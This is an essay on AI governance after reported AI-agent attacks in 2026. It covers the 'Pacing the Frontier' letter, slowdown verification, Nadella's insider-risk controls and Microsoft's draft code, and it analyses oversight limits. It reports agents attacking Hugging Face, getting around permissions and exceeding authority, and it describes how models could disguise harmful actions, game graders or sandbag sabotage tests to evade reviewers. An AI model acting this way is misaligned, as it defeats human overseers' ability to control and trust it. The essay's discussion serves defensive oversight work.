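On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and more people signed later. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

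The signatories warned that automating AI research could speed up development until people could no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They wanted the US government to back work across countries on tools, both technical and political, that would make it possible to "pace" that research. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford told Nolan that many signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one later.

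They turned to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if they both refuse than if they both cooperate. A company would lose customers and influence to its rivals if it slowed down alone, and it could gain even more by carrying on if they slowed down. An agreement helps only if each company can check that the others are keeping it and can resume work if they aren't.

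The comparison fits less well for someone who thinks winning the race would probably kill the winner too. That person would gain nothing by racing against rivals who had stopped. They would still need a way to verify that the rivals had stopped and to deal with anyone who thought the danger was exaggerated.

Researchers have started working on verification. Mowshowitz cites work shared by MIRI that found others can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if the developer reports enough about how it ran them. An inspector could then rerun a sample of a company's declared work and compare the numbers. This check would not reveal work on chips the company had kept secret, so inspectors would also need a way to find large stocks of chips. In a plan responding to the letter, the Washington think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines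 on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

Schneier lists pausing AI research among the measures he considers futile. He writes that regulation has to be global, which "feels like an impossible prospect in today's world". The signatories largely agree with his diagnosis, saying that neither companies nor countries can easily slow down alone. But they want somebody to start building the missing tools, while he concludes that defenders should get the best AI available. A government could do both, because funding research into verification wouldn't stop a hospital from using a strong model to check its software.

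Other critics thought the letter was too weak. In Mowshowitz's account, Nate Soares compared AI to a bridge that some experts gave a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilisation and others more than 90%. Soares said that anyone responsible for such a bridge would close it immediately and wouldn't begin a statement by promising better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought many signatories wouldn't have signed a call to stop. Before the Hugging Face attack, he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down because he thought it was premature and the available tools were poor.

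The letter is poor evidence of how many AI company employees expect a takeover. Mowshowitz reports that Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Those staff numbers presumably include many people who don't do research, and employees may have had reasons to stay silent. The letter's wording also let people sign without accepting any particular view of the danger, which Mowshowitz considered a strength.

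Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more explicit in September, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had paused parts of its development after the attack on Hugging Face, but it released GPT-6 Astra within days of Axios reporting his warning. Not every company leader shares the concern. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that the talk at rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

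### Treating a model as an insider

Organisations that use AI can protect themselves without waiting for a treaty. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that they should treat every advanced model as an insider risk, the security term for the danger that someone with legitimate access will cause harm. Constantin (2026) summarises his reasoning in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. Engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights the way they can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code. Even a model that isn't malicious is a risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake or be compromised by an attacker.

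Nadella wants companies to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". In practice, a company could buy the model from an AI developer but would use software outside the model to control what it can reach and do. He also said that companies shouldn't simply rely on the model maker's assurances, as Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) reported.

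In the hospital, the appointments agent would have its own account and no access to the pharmacy. It would need a person's approval for anything that staff couldn't easily undo. The hospital would keep the logs on a system that the agent couldn't alter, and would not let the agent or another copy of it audit the agent's work. Authorised staff could stop the agent mid-task. The hospital would have to rehearse this, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a hundred bookings could leave patients without appointments. If something went wrong, the hospital would tell the people affected.

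Both threat models justify these controls, because none of them depends on why the agent misbehaves. Restricted access limits the damage if a criminal steals the agent's password, someone hides instructions in an intake form, or the agent has picked up an aim its developer didn't intend. Staff can use the emergency stop in all three cases. They can also use it regardless of what other countries do, which makes it much more practical than the nationally mandated kill switches that Schneier criticises.

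The approach also suits Microsoft, which sells software for managing identities, permissions and security. But a company could follow it using another supplier's tools, and security teams have managed human insiders in similar ways for decades.

Nadella's controls work from outside the model. In September, Microsoft had also published a draft code of conduct meant to shape its models' behavior through training. The draft would require models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). A model would also have to count any violation of the code as a failure, so an agent that broke into another company to complete a task would have failed even if it got the right answer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the Hugging Face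 attack "a warning shot".

Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft had not yet trained any models on the code. It planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide development from 2027. The draft bans both offensive cyber operations and attempts to evade human oversight. Penetration testers use the same techniques as criminals, so defenders will need to know what Microsoft means by "offensive".

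Training alone can't enforce the code, because a model may learn to game its grader instead. Controls outside the model are meant to limit the damage when that happens.

### When the insider is more capable than its overseers

Outside controls also have limits, and one of the most important is how well reviewers can recognise trouble. Suppose the hospital's staff review a random 1% of the agent's actions. If a harmful plan took 50 actions and each would look wrong to a reviewer, staff would have about a 40% chance of catching at least one. If the agent disguised its actions so well that reviewers recognised only one in ten, that chance would fall to about 5%. If it could also do the same harm in five actions, the chance would be about 0.5%. Reviewing more actions would help much less if the reviewers didn't understand what they saw.

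The other controls weaken for similar reasons. An agent that is better at hacking than the people who set its permissions may find a way around them, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A manager's approval means little if the manager can't judge the agent's plan or the agent is very persuasive. A second model might catch what people miss, but a weaker one could be fooled and an equally capable one might have the same faults. Nadella considers transparent reasoning "non-negotiable" but concedes that nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably give a faithful account of itself.

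A company also can't rely on deterrence with AI as it partly does with human insiders. AI may even help build its own controls. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios. If that share includes the tools that monitor Claude, people have to check that code especially carefully.

Soares thinks security measures will be useless once AI systems are seriously improving themselves. "What good are security measures?" he asked in his response to the letter. Mowshowitz replied that they help at the margin and are necessary but not sufficient. Both agree that such measures couldn't contain a superintelligent system indefinitely. But Mowshowitz's point applies before such a system exists, when good controls might expose problems in weaker models and give researchers time to fix them.

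A company can test its current controls by having people or another model attempt harmless sabotage and measuring the share of attempts that reviewers catch. If that share falls with each new model, the company has a reason to restrict those models before anything goes wrong. The test will make the controls look better than they are if the person or model attempting the sabotage is less capable than the real model, or if a model attempting it deliberately does badly.

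### Whether talk of doom crowds out present harms

Critics have long complained that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, people who warn about takeover may be weakening work that practitioners consider more urgent, even if they spend none of the practitioners' money.

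Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this at the University of Zurich in three online experiments with 10,800 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, others read headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. The researchers then compared how concerned the groups were about different risks.

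The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People in all the groups remained much more concerned about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs than about threats to humanity's existence. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

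The experiments averaged 3,600 participants each, so they would probably have detected a large distraction effect. The result is good evidence that ordinary people can worry about more than one kind of AI risk at a time. But the participants read only a few headlines in a survey, which is very different from the months of alarming coverage that followed Coxon's resignation in 2026.

The experiments also can't show what happens to budgets or laws. A person can be very concerned about both extinction and fraud, since worrying about one doesn't require worrying less about the other. But a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to take a day from one subject to give it to another, and a regulator that hires five experts on superintelligence may not be able to afford five on fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the Zurich result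 leaves open how institutions set their agendas and distribute funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Researchers could test the claim about institutions by comparing spending, hearings and new rules on present harms before and after a surge in warnings about extinction. They would have to account for the possibility that alarm might increase total attention to AI risks. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, warnings about losing control of AI and demands for better security often came from the same people.

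### The UK institute's change of name

The British government changed the priorities of its AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud or child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

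In this case, concerns about security did more than fears of AI catastrophe to lower the priority of bias, a present harm. The government justified the change by citing national security and crime, which practitioners also put near the top of their priorities. The institute continued to work on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI systems under control.

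The institute's work since then has often served both threat models at once. In its July 2026 hacking exercise, for example, the staff set out to measure the agents' ability, but the logs also gave alignment researchers evidence of how far the agents would exceed their authority.
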